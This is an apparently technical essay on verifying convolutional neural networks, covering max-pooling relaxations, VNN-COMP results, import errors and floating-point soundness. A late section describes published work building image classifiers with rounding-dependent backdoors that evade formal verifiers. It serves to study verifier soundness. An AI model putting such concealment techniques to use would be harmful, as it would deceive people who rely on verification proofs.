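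The printed layer sizes imply that the pooling windows in convSmall move by one pixel, so neighbouring windows overlap and pooling barely shrinks the feature map. For the MNIST version, those sizes imply 4,288 ReLUs after the convolutions and another 14,016 in the chains. The more common stride of 2 would require far fewer ReLUs.

Bai and colleagues wanted to measure how much precision each operation loses, to find out whether pooling or ReLU was the bigger problem. They planned to estimate every neuron's true range by feeding random images from the input set through the network. They first tried this on a single linear layer with 784 inputs, where the exact range can be computed, and found that even a million samples covered far too narrow a range. If all the weights had the same magnitude, a million samples would reach only about a tenth of the true radius, because random changes to the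 pixels mostly cancel, whereas the worst case shifts every pixel in the harmful direction. They abandoned the measurement, and the question remains open.

### The comparison with α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN makes additional assumptions about pooling layers, so Bai and colleagues built three separate MNIST networks for it, all with a pooling stride equal to the window size. On the smallest network with ordinary training and $\epsilon=0.03$, CAPM verified 66% of the images and α,β-CROWN verified none. With PGD training, CAPM verified 95% and α,β-CROWN verified 37%. On the largest network, at $\epsilon=0.01$, CAPM verified 95% and α,β-CROWN verified none.

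The table compares CAPM with only the first stage of α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that relies on branch and bound for most of the difficult cases. Bai and colleagues switched α,β-CROWN to matrix mode so that branch and bound could run on networks with max-pooling, but then counted every image that needed branch and bound as not verified, because each took more than 13 GB of graphics memory or more than five minutes. CAPM itself also took more than five minutes per image on convBig (338 seconds), and PRIMA took over an hour and a half.

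The memory limit would matter less on other hardware. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor with 24 GB of memory in the 2025 competition.

### Branching on pooling and later work

When max-pooling is written as a chain of ReLUs, branch and bound splits on the sign of each difference, as it does for any other ReLU. The chain's main practical advantage is that every complete verifier for ReLU networks can then handle max-pooling. If four inputs could be the maximum, there are three differences and up to eight combinations of signs. Splitting the last link first avoids some of these cases, because the last input is the maximum whenever its difference is positive, regardless of the earlier signs. A method that treats max-pooling as one operator can instead create one case for each input that could be the maximum, which gives four.

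A verifier can also split the range of a single input. In the top left window of the example, it could split the range of neuron (1,1) at 2.6. Above 2.6, that neuron dominates and the maximum is linear. Below 2.6, the range shrinks from [2.1, 3.9] to [2.1, 2.6], so DeepPoly's constant falls from 3.9 to 2.6.

α,β-CROWN has since extended its branching beyond ReLUs with a method called GenBaB, which handles general non-linear functions. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the tool's developers entered it on every benchmark in 2025, including those with max-pooling. The difficulties that Bai and colleagues met may no longer apply, but nobody seems to have repeated their comparison with branch and bound switched on.

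Computing joint constraints for all neurons takes too long, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, select two or three neurons from one layer, using a score adapted from branching heuristics. Their method splits these neurons into cases, bounds a combination of them in each case, and keeps the loosest bound, which holds in all cases. They added the method to Marabou, which then solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 when it used DeepPoly's bounds alone.

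The gain doesn't extend to the one tested network with a max layer, which has 511 hidden neurons and also contains ReLU and sign layers. Marabou solved 18 of its 36 queries both with and without the new method, averaging 6,138 seconds with it and 6,742 without. A third version, which computed joint constraints for nearly all neurons, solved none within the time limit of almost four hours. All the networks were fully connected, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on pooled feature maps. The sign layer may also account for some of the difficulty.

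Max-pooling has a marginal place in the field's shared benchmarks. Kaulen and colleagues list 25 benchmarks for the 2025 competition, and four of them include max-pooling:

| Benchmark | Other non-linear operations | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, photographs | ReLU | 138 million | up to about 150,000 |
| Traffic Signs Recognition | sign | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
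| Collins Aerospace | leaky ReLU, squares | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |
| CCTSDB | ReLU, clipping | 100,000 | 2 |

All four benchmarks were in the extended track, which holds those that fewer than half of the participating teams voted to include in the regular track. The teams may have had reasons other than max-pooling for their votes, such as the size of VGGNet16 or the sign functions in the traffic-sign networks. Still, few tools are tested on max-pooling in the competition. Four of the seven tools competed on VGGNet16, and only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, competed on the other three benchmarks.

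## What convolutional networks cost to verify

Researchers disagree about what makes convolutional networks hard to verify. Some attribute the difficulty to the representation, because matrices and coefficient arrays become too large to fit in memory, and think a better data structure would fix this. Others attribute it to the number of unstable ReLUs, since each one can double the number of cases however the verifier stores the convolution.

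A rough calculation favours the second view. In the worst case, each unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a verifier that handles each case $s$ times as fast can handle $\log_2 s$ more unstable ReLUs in the same time. CNN-Cert's 17-fold speed-up over an unrolled network allows four more. GPUPoly's 68,000-fold speed-up, much of which came from hardware and training, allows 16. But the worst case is pessimistic, since good bounds close most cases early. Having fewer cases also doesn't help a verifier that runs out of memory on the first one.

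### The sources of cost in VGG-16

VGG-16 classifies 224×224 colour photographs. It has thirteen convolutions with 3×3 kernels, in five blocks that are each followed by max-pooling, and then three dense layers. The counts below follow from this architecture.

| Part of the network | ReLUs | Parameters | ReLUs that one colour value can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1, 224×224, 64 channels | 6.42 million | 38,720 | 2,176 |
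| Block 2, 112×112, 128 channels | 3.21 million | 221,440 | 9,472 |
| Block 3, 56×56, 256 channels | 2.41 million | 1.48 million | 51,200 |
| Block 4, 28×28, 512 channels | 1.20 million | 5.90 million | 157,696 |
| Block 5, 14×14, 512 channels | 0.30 million | 7.08 million | 189,952 |
| Dense layers | 8,192 | 123.6 million | 8,192 |
| Total | 13.6 million | 138 million | 418,688 |

The parameter count, which papers often quote as the size of a network, is a poor measure of the work a verifier has to do. In VGG-16, the dense layers have 89% of the parameters but only 0.06% of the ReLUs. The first convolution has 1,792 parameters but produces 3.2 million pre-activations, because it reuses the same weights at 50,176 positions. A dense network with the same 138 million parameters in layers of 4,096 neurons would have only about 34,000 neurons, 400 times fewer than VGG-16.

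| Source of cost | In VGG-16 | Peculiar to convolutional networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Many neurons for few parameters | 13.6 million ReLUs | Yes |
| Bounds on hidden neurons | up to 13.6 million backward passes | No, but convolutional networks have more neurons to bound |
| Depth | 16 layers with weights | No |
| Unstable ReLUs | varies with the image, ε and the training | No |
| Input dimension | 1 to 150,528 values that can change | No |
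| Number of classes | 999 margins | No |

Data structures matter most in the first two rows. A verifier with full arrays would need 41 TB to bound the second convolution's neurons by linear functions of the first's, and branching would not solve that problem. Patches reduce the memory needed to 7.4 GB, which fits on one graphics card.

In both convolutional and dense networks, depth increases the number of backward steps and loosens the bounds. The verifier has to trace the neurons of the $k$-th layer back through $k$ layers to reach the pixels, so 17 convolutional layers of equal size take $1+2+\dots+17=153$ layer-steps, while five take 15. The bounds loosen because each relaxed layer widens the intervals on which the next relaxation depends.

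The number of classes adds much less work. Each rival class needs its own margin, so CIFAR-100 needs 99 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, needs 199. Each margin takes a backward pass from the last layer, and a few hundred of these add little to the passes for the hidden neurons. However, a verifier may have to branch separately for each rival it cannot rule out immediately.

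### Adding unstable ReLUs without changing the function

The running example makes it possible to change the number of unstable ReLUs and nothing else. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the neuron with the largest value in each pooling window lies in [2.4, 3.6], so its ReLU is stable. For any $z$,

$$z=3+\mathrm{ReLU}(z-3)-\mathrm{ReLU}(3-z),$$

so a developer could replace each of those four neurons with the expression on the right. The network would still compute the same scores for every image in the input set. But both new ReLUs are unstable, and the total rises from 4 to 12. The two ReLUs in a pair always have opposite signs, so each pair doubles the number of cases once, from 16 to 256 in all.

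The bound also becomes looser. The triangle relaxation adds an error of up to 0.3 in either direction to each replaced neuron, and the smallest margin that a linear solver can prove falls from 1.2 to 0.4. The convolution and the way the verifier stores it don't change.

Kaulen and colleagues describe a benchmark built on the same principle. Its generator, Relusplitter, takes a network and a property and makes stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 instances, PyRAT 77 and nnenum 24. These totals combine original and altered networks, both dense and convolutional, so they don't measure how much harder the alteration makes an instance. Separate totals for original and altered networks would be good evidence on the disagreement.

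Dense networks can also be very hard to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes random logical formulas as networks with one hidden layer of at most 700 neurons. Each input stands for a true-or-false variable, and a counterexample exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. These networks fit easily in memory under any representation, but nnenum solved only 44 of the 100 instances, compared with 15 of 18 on VGG-16.

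### Few moving pixels in a very large network

The input sets explain the VGG-16 result, which otherwise looks odd. The benchmark's properties range from changes to a single "pixel" to changes to all 150,528. These "pixels" are colour values, since 150,528 is 224×224×3.

If only one input value can change, most neurons stay constant. The change affects at most 3×3 positions in the first convolution and 5×5 in the second. Each pooling layer roughly halves the width of the affected area, and each further convolution widens it by two. For a value near the middle of the photograph, the last column of the VGG-16 table gives the maximum numbers of affected ReLUs, which add up to 3% of all ReLUs in the network. An ordinary forward pass gives the exact values of the unaffected neurons. Many affected neurons also change too little to cross zero. In the running example, moving the top left pixel by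 up to 0.1 changes two of the 16 pre-activations but makes no ReLU unstable.

An ImageStar also needs less memory when fewer input values can change. In the first layer of VGG-16, the generator for one changeable value takes 12.8 MB, while the generators for all 150,528 values take 1.9 TB.

The number of cases also grows more slowly when only one input value can change, because the input set is then a line segment. The input to a first-layer ReLU changes sign at most once along this segment, so $N$ such ReLUs cut it into at most $N+1$ pieces instead of $2^N$. Later layers can cut those pieces further, and in theory the number can still grow exponentially with depth, but the verifier only has to handle short segments. It can also bisect the input range directly. Ten rounds give 1,024 pieces, each about a thousandth of the original width, whereas halving the range of every value in a 32×32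 colour photograph once would give $2^{3072}$ pieces.

The published totals are consistent with this explanation but don't test it, because they don't separate small changes from large ones. The cGAN benchmark does support it. Its networks generate a road scene and estimate the distance to a vehicle in it. They include convolutions, and some also include a vision transformer. They have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and three tools solved all 21 instances.

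### The 2025 competition

The VNN-COMP organisers ran every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and each team chose a machine with or without a graphics card. The timeouts for a benchmark could add up to about six hours. Tools earned no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the tool with the most points received a score of 100 and the others received a proportional share, so the 18 VGG-16 instances counted as much as 200 instances of another network.

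The table gives the number of instances each tool solved on convolutional benchmarks, including both proofs and counterexamples. A dash means the tool has no result. The table omits SobolBox, a sampling tool whose author says its proofs are unsound.

| Benchmark (instances) | Parameters | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | CORA | nnenum | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins RUL (62) | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
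| MetaRoom (100) | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 51 | 95 |
| MalBeWare (150) | 0.1 to 1.5 million | 150 | 146 | 139 | 97 | 137 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 | 112 | 86 | 10 | – | 190, disputed |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 3.6 million | 175 | 153 | 103 | 5 | – | 1 |
| VGG-16 (18) | 138 million | 18 | – | 14 | – | 15 | 1 |

Collins RUL predicts the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor readings, and its robustness properties let only 2 to 16 readings vary. MetaRoom classifies indoor objects as a camera moves, and MalBeWare classifies malware. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are ResNets with 17 to 19 convolutional layers.

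NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. They cannot all be correct, because α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the same instances, so the two tools' results must contradict each other on at least 19. The first scoring credited both tools in full, even though it accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property when replayed on the organisers' machine. A second scoring, which allowed a deviation of one in a million, penalised exactly 19 of NNV's answers.

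NNV's other 171 proofs must cover every instance for which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample, although α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 of them. NNV has one mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. That mode might well report nearly every instance as verified, though the totals don't establish that NNV used it here. On the similar TinyImageNet network, NNV solved one instance. The total of 190 is therefore poor evidence for ImageStars. Under the second scoring, NNV also lost its fifth place overall to nnenum.

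### Reading the results by representation

The way each verifier stores a convolution may not explain the differences between the table's columns. α,β-CROWN, which does best on most rows, uses patches by default. PyRAT and CORA propagate zonotopes forward, and nnenum and NNV do the same with ImageStars.

Tools that share a representation perform too differently for the choice between ImageStars, zonotopes and patches alone to explain their results. nnenum solves more instances than NNV on VGG-16 (15 to 1) and MalBeWare (137 to 53), but fewer on MetaRoom (51 to 95). PyRAT solves 103 TinyImageNet instances and CORA solves five, even though only CORA used a graphics card.

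Tools also differ in how they search for counterexamples, when they start to branch, which ReLU they split first and how much their developers tuned them for each benchmark. Better counterexample search alone can increase the number of instances a tool solves. On TinyImageNet, 38 of α,β-CROWN's 175 answers are counterexamples, and finding them doesn't require computing bounds.

Network size is also a poor predictor of the results. α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 instance but left 71 CIFAR-100 instances unsolved, although VGG-16 has at least 36 times as many parameters as the CIFAR-100 networks. On the CORA benchmark, whose dense networks have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons, it solved 153 of 180 instances, or 85%, close to its 87.5% on TinyImageNet. CORA had shorter timeouts, so the comparison is loose, but the strongest tool can still fail on a network with 1,750 hidden neurons and no convolutions.

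Both explanations seem to me to fit the evidence, with representation determining which networks a verifier can load and bound, and unstable ReLUs determining how many of the harder instances it then finishes.

 The two also interact. A verifier that saves memory by using intervals for hidden neurons, as CROWN-IBP does, makes more ReLUs look unstable.

### Training and filtering

Certified training adds a verifier's bounds to the training loss, so the weights move towards values for which the bounds are tight. In the running example, changing one parameter is enough to remove every unstable ReLU. Giving the kernel a bias of −0.3 lowers every pre-activation by 0.3, because all positions share the bias. The column of four unstable neurons then lies at or below zero for every image in the input set, which leaves one case to check instead of 16. The four pooled values also fall by 0.3 each, but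 this cancels in the margin, which stays at 2.

In real networks this reduces accuracy, as it did for the provably trained ResNet18 in the GPUPoly experiments. The 23,000-fold gap in median time between the two versions of that network is also the clearest evidence on the disagreement, because representation cannot explain any of the gap.

Training also made the competition's ResNets easier to verify. According to their proposers, it used CROWN, the same bound propagation method that many verifiers build on. Networks trained only for accuracy are likely to have more unstable ReLUs and yield fewer proofs.

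To make the benchmark harder, the proposers then removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. They kept a small proportion with known adversarial examples (about 18% for CIFAR-100). α,β-CROWN's 137 proofs on TinyImageNet are therefore all for images on which plain CROWN failed, so the share of solved instances does not measure the share of all images on which the network is provably robust.

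In the MetaRoom benchmark, a camera moves along or around a single axis, by distances on the order of 0.00001 metres or angles on the order of 0.00025 degrees. The benchmark records the lowest and highest value that each of 5,376 colour values takes during the movement, and lets each vary independently within that range. This replaces a one-dimensional set of images with a 5,376-dimensional box, which includes many images that no camera position produces. Proofs over the box are still valid for the camera, and most tools succeed because the ranges are so narrow. These results are therefore little evidence of how a network would handle movements large enough for a robot to detect.

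### The 2026 competition

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues list thirteen tools in this order: α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate. The CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, MetaRoom, Collins RUL and VGG-16 benchmarks each returned with the same number of instances as before, and VGG-16 moved into the regular track.

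The rules for contradictory answers changed, and a counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it earns full points, but the organisers cannot use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

nnenum's developers changed how it handles sparse operations such as convolution, so that it uses less memory. They entered it in only twelve of the benchmarks, and the overall score adds up all of them, so its eleventh place doesn't show that the change failed. But some of the same developers also entered Vibecheck, which finished second. They wrote it with an AI coding assistant over two months, and it combines star sets with zonotopes, optimised ReLU slopes, and branch and bound on a graphics card.

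SuperSimple is a basic tool that organiser Konstantin Kaulen entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if neither proves the property. It uses auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN also builds, so the two tools can represent convolutions in the same way. α,β-CROWN mainly adds branch and bound and tighter constraints. It came first and SuperSimple came ninth, but this is not a clean test of the value of branching because SuperSimple ran on a machine without a graphics card.

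### An experiment that would separate the two

α,β-CROWN already contains most of what a proper ablation needs, because users can switch it between patches and matrix mode. The experimenter would run both modes on the same networks, images and graphics card, with the same ReLU slopes and the same order of splitting. Apart from rounding, both runs would then compute the same bounds and create the same cases. Any difference in memory, in cases per second or in instances solved would come from the representation.

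Matrix mode will run out of memory on some networks. For those, a third run should use interval bounds for the hidden layers that do not fit in memory, as a user would have to. Comparing the number of unstable ReLUs in this run and in the patches run would show how many are due to poor bounds and how many to the network itself.

A second part of the experiment would keep patches throughout and add unstable ReLUs in steps, using a transformation like Relusplitter's that doesn't change the function the network computes. The experimenter could repeat both parts on an ordinarily trained copy of each ResNet. If representation is the main obstacle, switching modes should change the totals more than adding a few dozen unstable ReLUs does. CNN-Cert's timing comparisons with unrolled networks are the closest published substitute, but they cover only incomplete verification, with no branching.

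### Euclidean budgets and the shape of the set

A third factor, the tightness of the relaxation, can matter as much as memory or the number of cases. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies it for inputs within a fixed Euclidean distance of an image, which form a ball. Verifiers such as α-CROWN relax the ReLUs over a box of separate intervals, and the corners of the box around an $n$-dimensional ball are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a factor of about 55.

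SDP-CROWN, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, intersects the box with an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the neurons. But a convolution maps the input ball to a tilted ellipsoid, because neighbouring neurons share pixels. In the running example with a Euclidean budget of 0.1, neurons (1,1) and (2,1) share four of their six pixels, so they tend to rise and fall together. Their difference can change by at most 0.2, but the box allows a change of 0.49 and the aligned ellipse, computed for these two neurons, allows 0.45.

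The new method keeps the tilted set itself, described as the image of the previous layer's set under the weights, and gets 0.2. This description is exact for the first layer, but errors from earlier layers carry over to later ones. The method also adjusts the slopes of the linear bounds to fit the smaller set. SDP-CROWN made this adjustment only in part.

Using the tilted set directly would require a large, dense matrix to be positive semidefinite, which takes a lot of computation to enforce. Chiu and colleagues instead require that, after rescaling, each diagonal entry be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This condition is stricter but easy to check. For convolutional layers, their code exploits the convolution's sparsity and never builds the dense matrices, which makes the tighter relaxation practical.

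On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, Chiu and colleagues report gains in verified accuracy of 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, and 27% to 63.5% once they add branch and bound. None of the five networks was specially trained to limit how strongly outputs react to inputs, as SDP-CROWN required for good results, so the gains are more relevant to ordinary networks than most competition scores are. However, the gains do not apply to the competition's per-pixel budgets, where the input set is already a box. Chiu and colleagues also observe that branch and bound with linear relaxations usually becomes less effective as the budget grows, because the number of unstable neurons rises quickly.

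## Whether the verified model is the network that runs

A verifier proves properties of a list of equations over real numbers, but the network that classifies images is a program that loads a file, follows one library's conventions and rounds the result of almost every operation. Szász and colleagues argue that any verification effort has to include the deployment environment, because an attacker can otherwise hide harmful behaviour from the verifier. Many verification papers instead treat the difference between the equations and the program as an engineering detail.

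The importer must be correct. If it misreads the padding or the order of a vector, the verifier analyses a different network, whose scores can differ from the real network's by any amount. Rounding usually changes the scores of an ordinary network by only a few millionths, so whether it matters depends on the size of the margin and on whether someone built the network to exploit rounding.

### The order of the flattened vector

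PyTorch and ONNX flatten a feature map channel by channel, as CAPM's formula does. In a map with $C$ channels, $H$ rows and $W$ columns, entry $(c,h,w)$ goes to position

$$cHW+hW+w.$$

TensorFlow by default keeps the channels of each pixel together and sends the same entry to

$$(hW+w)C+c.$$

With one channel the two formulas agree, so the running example needs a second kernel to show the difference. If that kernel is the negative of the first, the pooled channels are (3, 3, 3, 3) and (3, 0, 3, 0). Flattening them gives (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 0, 3, 0) in PyTorch's order and (3, 3, 3, 0, 3, 3, 3, 0) in TensorFlow's. If class A's score is the sum of the first four entries and class B's is the sum of the last four, A wins 12 to 6 in PyTorch's order, but the classes tie at 9 in TensorFlow's.

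A converter from TensorFlow to ONNX therefore has to transpose the map before flattening it, or reorder the columns of the first dense matrix. Networks that average each channel to a single number before the head, as many ResNets do, avoid the problem. In that case $H=W=1$, and both formulas reduce to $c$.

Swapping rows and columns can be harder to notice. MATLAB, for example, stores arrays column by column, so a verifier written in MATLAB has to reorder the entries of an ONNX network's feature maps. Suppose that the deployed version of the original one-channel example flattened its pooled map column by column, while the verifier did so row by row. Both would give scores of 8 and 6 on the original image, because all four pooled values are 3. At $\epsilon=0.1$ the verifier would prove a margin of at least 1.2. But an image in which every row is 0.9, 1.1, 0.1, −0.1 has the pooled map

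$$\begin{pmatrix}2.4&3.6\\2.4&3.6\end{pmatrix},$$

which the deployed network would flatten to (2.4, 2.4, 3.6, 3.6). Its scores would be 6.8 and 7.2, so class B would win and the proof would be worthless.

A developer can catch this error by setting $\epsilon$ to zero. The verifier's lower and upper bounds then coincide, and they should match the deployed network's scores up to rounding. Random images are better test inputs than a tidy example because their pooled values differ.

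### Padding on one side, and averages over the border

Many networks use automatic "same" padding, which chooses the border so that an input of side $h$ gives an output of side $\lceil h/s\rceil$ at stride $s$. With a kernel of side $k$, the total padding along each axis is

$$\max\big((\lceil h/s\rceil-1)\,s+k-h,\;0\big).$$

For a width of 4, a kernel of side 3 and a stride of 2, the total padding is one column. It can't be split between two sides, so the library has to put it on the left or the right. TensorFlow puts the extra column on the right and the extra row at the bottom. ONNX has a setting for each choice, `SAME_UPPER` for the right and bottom and `SAME_LOWER` for the left and top.

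On the running example's image, with stride 2, the two choices give these pre-activations:

$$\text{right and bottom: }\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\text{left and top: }\begin{pmatrix}-2&2\\-3&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

An importer that replaced TensorFlow's padding with a symmetric border of width 1 would produce the right-hand matrix. The output would have the correct size, because the kernel never reaches the extra column on the right, but every value would be wrong. CAPM's kernel index $m+p-sm'$ still works for one-sided padding if $p$ is the top padding for rows and the left padding for columns. Bottom and right padding affect only the size of the output.

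Average pooling has a different ambiguity at the border, because the average may or may not count the border cells. Suppose the running example pooled its 4×4 map after the ReLU, using a 2×2 window, stride 2 and padding 1. The window in the middle of the top edge would contain two neurons with value 2 and two border cells. The average is 1 if the border cells count and 2 if they don't. PyTorch counts them by default and ONNX doesn't, so a well-written exporter records the setting in the file. Both versions are linear, so the verifier only needs the right weight for this window, ¼ or ½. Zhang and Xu's pooling matrix uses ¼ everywhere and so counts the border. Max-pooling needs a different border value, minus infinity.

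### Folding normalisation into a convolution

Image classifiers usually rescale their pixels first. Let $x$ be a pixel between 0 and 1, and let the network work with $x'=2x-1$, which lies between −1 and 1. It is tempting to fold this step into the first convolution, so that the verifier can work with ordinary pixels. For a neuron with bias $b$ and weights $w_i$ on real pixels,

$$\sum_i w_i(2x_i-1)+b = 2\sum_i w_ix_i + \Big(b-\sum_i w_i\Big).$$

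The new weights are twice the old weights, and the new bias is the old bias minus the sum of the old weights. This is exact without padding. With padding, the network adds a border of zeros after rescaling the input, so the sum must leave out any weights that fall on the border, and it therefore depends on the neuron's position.

The nine weights of the running kernel add up to 0, so a uniform correction leaves the bias at 0. That is right in the interior. At row 2, column 1, however, the left column of the kernel lies on the border, and the remaining weights add up to −3. The correct bias there is 3. On the original image the rescaled pixels in column 2 are all 1, so the true pre-activation is −3, while the folded network with a uniform bias gives −6. The correct biases for all sixteen neurons are

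$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0&-2\\3&0&0&-3\\3&0&0&-3\\2&0&0&-2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The error is equivalent to using the wrong border colour. In ordinary pixel units, the real network, which rescales its input, has a mid-grey border of ½, which becomes 0 after rescaling, while the folded network has a black border. On a black image, the real network outputs 3 at the left edge of rows 2 and 3, and the folded network outputs 0 there.

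An importer can fix this by padding with ½, by giving each position its own bias, or by leaving the normalisation as a separate layer. The unrolled matrix $W$ has no weights for the border, so the correction to each bias is minus the sum of the corresponding row. Another option is to leave the network unchanged and rescale the input set. The budget must then double, since a change of 0.1 in $x$ is a change of 0.2 in $x'$. Using 0.1 for the rescaled pixels would prove robustness for only half the intended budget.

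Batch normalisation placed directly after a convolution doesn't have this problem. If it scales a channel by $a$ and shifts it by $t$, then

$$a\,(w\cdot x+b)+t=(aw)\cdot x+(ab+t).$$

Folding batch normalisation into the convolution before it does not change the output, even at the padded border. A weight multiplied by a padding zero still gives zero after the weight is scaled by $a$, and the shift is the same at every position, so one bias per channel is enough. With $a=2$ and $t=-1$, the pre-activation of −3 at row 2, column 1 becomes −7 whether or not the importer folds the layers. If batch normalisation came directly before a padded convolution, folding it forwards would cause the same border error as folding input normalisation.

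### Rounding and the order of additions

Even if the importer reads the network perfectly, the verified model can still differ from the running network in its arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so $2^{24}+1$ rounds to $2^{24}$. As Szász and colleagues point out, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ therefore gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the program subtracts before it adds the 1. The result of a floating-point sum can thus depend on the order of the additions, and convolutions involve long sums. With 32 input channels and a 3×3 kernel, each output is a sum of 288 products. A graphics processor divides such sums among many threads, and the order in which it combines the partial results can depend on the hardware, the library and the number of images it processes at once.

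Some convolution routines also calculate a different expression. Winograd's method, for instance, finds two neighbouring outputs of a kernel row $(g_0,g_1,g_2)$ over pixels $d_0,\dots,d_3$ with four multiplications instead of six:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1&=(d_0-d_2)\,g_0, & m_2&=(d_1+d_2)\,\tfrac{g_0+g_1+g_2}{2},\\
m_3&=(d_2-d_1)\,\tfrac{g_0-g_1+g_2}{2}, & m_4&=(d_1-d_3)\,g_2.
\end{aligned}$$

The outputs are $m_1+m_2+m_3$ and $m_2-m_3-m_4$. Over the real numbers they equal the usual sums, but the rounding differs. In an extreme case, with the kernel (1, 0, 0) and pixels (1, 0, $2^{25}$, 0), the first output should be 1, but in 32-bit arithmetic $m_1$ rounds to $-2^{25}$, the other two terms are $2^{24}$ each, and the result is 0.

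For ordinary networks the differences are small. If a program adds $n$ products in any order, a classical bound limits the error to about $n\cdot2^{-24}$ times the sum of their absolute values. For 288 products that factor is 0.000017. In the running example at $\epsilon=0.1$, the errors in all the layers together change the margin by at most about 0.00001, far less than the proven margin of 1.2.

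The precision may be lower than the developer thinks, though. On recent Nvidia graphics processors, PyTorch's default settings have allowed convolutions to round their inputs to 11 significant binary digits. That could change a pre-activation in the running example by about 0.002, which is too little to threaten a proven margin of 1.2 but enough to erase one of 0.001.

### Networks designed to exploit rounding

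Jia and Rinard (2020) observed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that verifiers usually reason about real numbers, although both the verifier and the network run in floating point. They constructed adversarial images that exploited this difference. By also altering the network's weights or architecture, they could make the verifier CROWN return wrong results.

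Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier bounds the outputs of the real-number network, even though the verifier rounds. A practically sound verifier bounds every output the deployed program can produce. They prove that interval arithmetic can be theoretically sound and still miss a possible output, because it adds numbers in one order while the deployed program may use another. Running the verifier at higher precision does not help, since that only bounds the real-number network more accurately.

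To test this, they added backdoors to a convolutional MNIST classifier. Each backdoor contains a neuron that adds fixed inputs. The sum varies with the precision or the order of the additions, and this result switches the class predictions. The table shows the accuracy of one such network in eight settings. Flux is a machine-learning library for Julia.

| Library and processor | One image at a time | Ten images at a time |
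|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CPU | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| PyTorch, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |
| Flux, CPU | 98.11% | 0.11% |
| Flux, GPU | 0.11% | 98.11% |

With the same weights and images, accuracy on a graphics processor rises from almost 0% to 98% when the batch size increases from one image to ten.

They then ran ten verifier configurations, including DeepPoly, DeepZ, MIPVerify and several versions of β-CROWN, on backdoored networks. All ten detected the backdoor in the table, because interval arithmetic in the usual order covers the other outcomes of its sum. None detected the backdoors that depended on precision, or the hardest of those that depended on order. The precision backdoors did activate, but the hardest order-dependent one didn't activate in any of the eight settings, so its threat is so far theoretical.

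These results are conclusive about untrusted networks. They give much less reason to worry about a network that its own developer trained in the normal way, because such training is unlikely to produce neurons that add and subtract huge numbers. How much the results matter therefore depends on whether the person relying on the proof trusts whoever supplied the weights.

Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, and they propose no practically sound verifier. A verifier could avoid that search by widening every neuron's interval by the classical error bound, which covers all orders of addition at a given precision. For $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ that bound is about 4, so the interval around the true value of 1 would run from −3 to 5 and include the 0 that the backdoor depends on. For ordinary neurons the widening would be tiny. This seems a workable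 defence against reordering, although Winograd's method and lower precisions would each need their own error bound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on a limit on how much a network can amplify a change in its input.

### What verifiers claim about their own arithmetic

The developers of DeepPoly and DeepZ claim soundness under floating-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues would class as theoretical soundness. Szász and colleagues also count CROWN among the methods that bound the real-number value correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the wrong results that Jia and Rinard got from CROWN, and their working counterexample is better evidence than Szász and colleagues' general description.

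Among the tools in the annual competition, PyRAT is the one whose developers make the clearest claim. Their 2025 entry, which Kaulen and colleagues reproduce, describes it as "maintaining floating-point soundness". The 2026 entry limits this claim to runs on a CPU. PyRAT ran on a machine without a graphics processor in 2025 but on one with a graphics processor in 2026, and the claim doesn't cover any proof computed on the graphics processor. Szász and colleagues did not test PyRAT, so it is unclear whether the claim covers every order in which the deployed network might perform its additions.

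### Replaying counterexamples

The competition uses ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX files, to decide which network is the real one. In 2025 the organisers discarded the outputs that tools reported with their counterexamples and recomputed them with ONNX Runtime. For 2026 Ladner and colleagues also fixed the versions of ONNX Runtime, ONNX and Python, and ran every check on a CPU.

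They dropped the tolerance on inputs because it changes the property being checked. At $\epsilon=0.249$ the running example is robust, with a smallest margin of 0.008. A tolerance of 0.002 per pixel would allow counterexamples with perturbations of up to 0.251, where class B can win by 0.008. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime also rounds. A counterexample very close to the boundary can pass or fail depending on how the program orders its operations. Fixing the software versions makes the verdict reproducible, but it still depends on the implementation.

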